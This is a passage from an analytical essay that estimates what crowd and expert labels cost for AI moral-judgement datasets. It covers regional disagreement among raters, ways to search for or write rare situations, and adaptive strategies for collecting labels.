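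The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions and recruited at least 500 people in each. They limited the share of young people and of each gender, and required at least 15% of participants to be 50 or over. Each person used a five-point scale to rate 40 items, including some obviously harmless comments to catch careless raters. Each of the 4,554 comments in the dataset received at least three ratings per region, or at least 24 in total.

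Davani and colleagues say they paid above the market rate but give no amount. The median participant took 13 minutes, so the work took roughly 930 hours in total. At an assumed $12 an hour plus a fee of one third, it would have cost about $15,000, or $3.30 per comment. This estimate excludes the people who failed the quality checks, and the actual cost depends on wages in each country.

Twenty-four ratings can estimate a worldwide split on one comment to within about 20 percentage points, if the raters are a fair sample. Three ratings per region are far too few to estimate a regional split on any single comment, though the thousands of ratings from each region show its general tendencies. Collecting 96 ratings per comment from every region would take about 3.5 million ratings and cost around $300,000 at the same assumed price.

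#### Disagreement within regions

Raters' judgements differed by region. For example, one comment asked whether growing public support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups considered it offensive, while most in the other four regions didn't. A builder who recruited in only one region would have confidently given this comment a label that most raters in half of the regions disagreed with.

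But people from the same region also disagreed a great deal. Reliability within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and reliability between each region and everyone else was 0.09 to 0.11. A dataset that adds countries therefore still needs many people in each one. Davani and colleagues also grouped participants by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. One group had a reliability of 0.18, higher than any region's, but two others were less consistent than most regions.

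Everyone in the sample had to be fluent in English. Fluent English speakers in Egypt or Brazil are likely to be more educated than their neighbours, and perhaps more familiar with American arguments. Translating the items would make the sample more representative, but someone would then have to check that each translation describes the same act with the same degree of disapproval.

### The price of a rare situation

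For rare situations, the main cost is finding the texts. If a type of situation appears once in every 10,000 texts, finding 100 examples means reading about a million texts. At five cents per text, this costs $50,000, or $500 per example.

Human error makes a random search even less attractive. If readers wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts, a million texts will produce about 10,000 false alarms along with the 100 real examples, so about 99% of the collection would be wrong without rechecking. Rechecking every flagged text once would add only about $500.

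#### Searching with a filter

The clearest measured saving comes from the Reddit study by Park, Seering and Bernstein. Their classifiers raised the share of norm-breaking comments among those workers read from one in 16 to one in five, so workers read about 70% fewer comments for each violation they found. The 70% figure is calculated from the reported rates and excludes the cost of building the classifiers.

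A language model could save far more money on very rare situations. Suppose the model catches 90% of the examples and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would have to process 1.1 million texts, which would cost about $440 at the earlier price of 0.04 cents per text. People would then check about 11,200 flagged texts for $560. The total of $1,000 is one-fiftieth of the cost of a random search.

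Both methods find only the kinds of example that the filter can already detect. The 10% that the model misses are likely to be the strangest, and may be the ones the builder most wanted. It would be sensible to spend part of the savings on checking a random sample of the rejected texts, although the examples are so rare that a sample of 10,000 would have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing any.

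#### Writing rare situations on purpose

Paying people to write rare situations is much cheaper than searching for them. Five minutes of a crowdworker's time costs $1.50, at $15 an hour plus a 20% fee. Even a philosopher paid $40 to spend an hour on each situation would cost less than a twelfth of the $500 for a random search.

Writers need direction, because people asked for any moral situation will tend to think of lying, stealing and cheating. Emelin and colleagues found it hard to get varied stories, so they gave workers semantically diverse norms as prompts. Each worker saw three norms and picked one. For rare subjects, assigning the norm would be better, since people given a choice will probably avoid the one that is hardest to write about.

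Moral Stories also provides some evidence about how well models handle unusual norms. Emelin and colleagues grouped the norms by meaning, trained a classifier on the more typical ones, and tested it on stories with the most isolated norms. Given both the norm and the action, it classified the action correctly 92% of the time. On two other test sets designed to prevent shortcuts based on wording, it scored 88% and 87%.

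So an unfamiliar norm was not an obstacle, at least when the model was told what the norm was. This is mildly reassuring about gaps in coverage, but all the norms were uncontroversial and fairly ordinary, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would judge a surgeon separating conjoined twins when only one can survive.

Written situations can't show how often something happens, and they contain only what the writers thought of. Nurses, prison officers and refugees have faced moral problems that few crowdworkers would imagine, and interviewing a dozen of them might improve coverage more than another thousand prompts.

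### Paying for more opinions only where they matter

Most situations are not contested, so buying 96 judgements for each one wastes money. A builder can start with five workers per situation and recruit 91 more only if the first five disagree. The table applies this method to the same assumed mix of 1,000 situations, at 5.3 cents a label.

| When to ask 91 more people | Total labels | Cost | 50–50 situations caught | 70–30 situations caught |
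|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 96,000 | $5,120 | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 |
| If any of the first five dissents | 37,100 | $1,980 | 47 of 50 | 124 of 150 |
| If fewer than four of the first five agree | 15,500 | $830 | 31 of 50 | 66 of 150 |

Asking more people after any dissent seems the best choice here, because it saves 61% and misses few of the evenly divided situations. The third option follows the ETHICS agreement rule but sends situations that fail it to more people instead of discarding them. It saves 84% but misses more than half of the 70–30 situations. These savings are calculated, not measured, and would shrink if more situations were contested.

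The builder should estimate the split in opinion from the 91 later judgements alone. The first five determined whether the situation went forward, so including them would make opinion look slightly more divided than it is.

#### Sending disputed situations to philosophers

In the example, about 115 situations fail the 4-of-5 rule. Having three philosophers each spend a minute judging every one would cost only about $230, but their verdicts would settle little because philosophers disagree on many hard cases.

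It would be better to pay for reasons than for votes. An hour of analysis for each of the 115 situations would cost $4,600 at $40 an hour. A full set of MoReBench criteria for each situation, at an estimated $51 to $97 per set, would cost $5,900 to $11,200 in total. Either would cost much more than the crowd's votes, but readers could learn why people disagree, which they can't learn from a 50–50 split.

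#### Using a model's uncertainty

Another option is to have a model read every situation and pay people to judge only the ones it is least certain about. The AUROC scores from ETHICS give a rough idea of the savings. Suppose 5% of situations are contested, uncertainty scores follow bell curves of equal width for contested and clear situations, and the builder accepts that 10% of the clear ones will be flagged by mistake.

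With RoBERTa's AUROC of 69%, the filter would catch 28% of the contested situations. People would judge about eight situations for each contested one they found, instead of 20 in a random sample, which would reduce the judging by about 60%. With ALBERT's AUROC of 56%, the filter would catch only 14% and reduce the judging by less than 30%.

Missing 72% of the contested situations is acceptable for a builder who has plenty of text and just needs some examples, but not for someone who wants to know which items in an existing dataset are contested. Newer models may well do better, but they often give nearly the same verdict every time on dilemmas that divide people, so anyone relying on their confidence should first check it against human judgements.

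Subject matter may be a more reliable guide to disagreement than earlier ratings. Davani and colleagues chose half of their comments because earlier raters had given them middling toxicity scores, which suggested disagreement. The labels for these comments had an average spread of 0.41. Another 40% of the comments mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation, and these divided people more, with an average spread of 0.47. The remaining 10% contained moral language and divided people least, at 0.31. A list of divisive subjects costs almost nothing to write, but it will miss disputes that nobody expected.

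### Would a larger budget fix the coverage?

These gaps exist partly because labels cost money, and a larger budget would close some of them. It would pay for more people per situation, more countries and better rates for difficult writing. The 50-judgement part of Social Chemistry 101 would probably have been larger if each breakdown had cost less.

A larger budget spent in the same way would mostly reproduce the same gaps. With ten times the grant and the same instructions, ETHICS would have ten times as many clear cases and still nothing on mercy killing. A random sample ten times as large contains ten times as many rare situations, but they still make up only one in 10,000 cases. Extra labels don't help either if the builder releases only the majority verdict.

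Spending the money differently would do more. If a builder paid a crowdworker $1.50 to write each contested situation and 96 people 30 cents each to spend a minute judging it, the $55,000 that funded ETHICS would pay for about 1,800 situations, each with a usable estimate of how opinion divides. With 96 people from each of eight regions, it would pay for about 240. Both datasets would be much smaller than ETHICS, which has 134,420 examples, and a builder who wants to test basic moral knowledge would be right to prefer the larger set.

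Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a different reason to doubt that more data of the same kind would be enough. They distinguish predicting the judgements that a given population would make about a question from applying a moral theory to the question and reaching a verdict that validly follows from the theory's principles. A language model could be good at either task and bad at the other.

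Extra crowd labels help with the prediction task, but 96 votes on a case of mercy killing don't show whether a Kantian or a utilitarian argument about it is sound. Kierans and colleagues argue that the field has no shared, expert-made record of which principles each theory endorses and how they apply in particular cases, so researchers have to create one for each new benchmark.

The position paper doesn't test whether such a record would improve models. Its proposal is also a weaker objection to spending money than it first appears, because experts could be paid to write the record. If philosophers earned $40 an hour and took an hour to apply one theory to one situation, applying five theories to each of 1,000 situations would cost $200,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

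It is more doubtful that the result would count as "ground truth". Two utilitarians can agree on the theory and still disagree about mercy killing, because they make different predictions about how doctors and families would behave if it were allowed. Even a perfect record of what each theory implies would not show which theory, if any, is correct.
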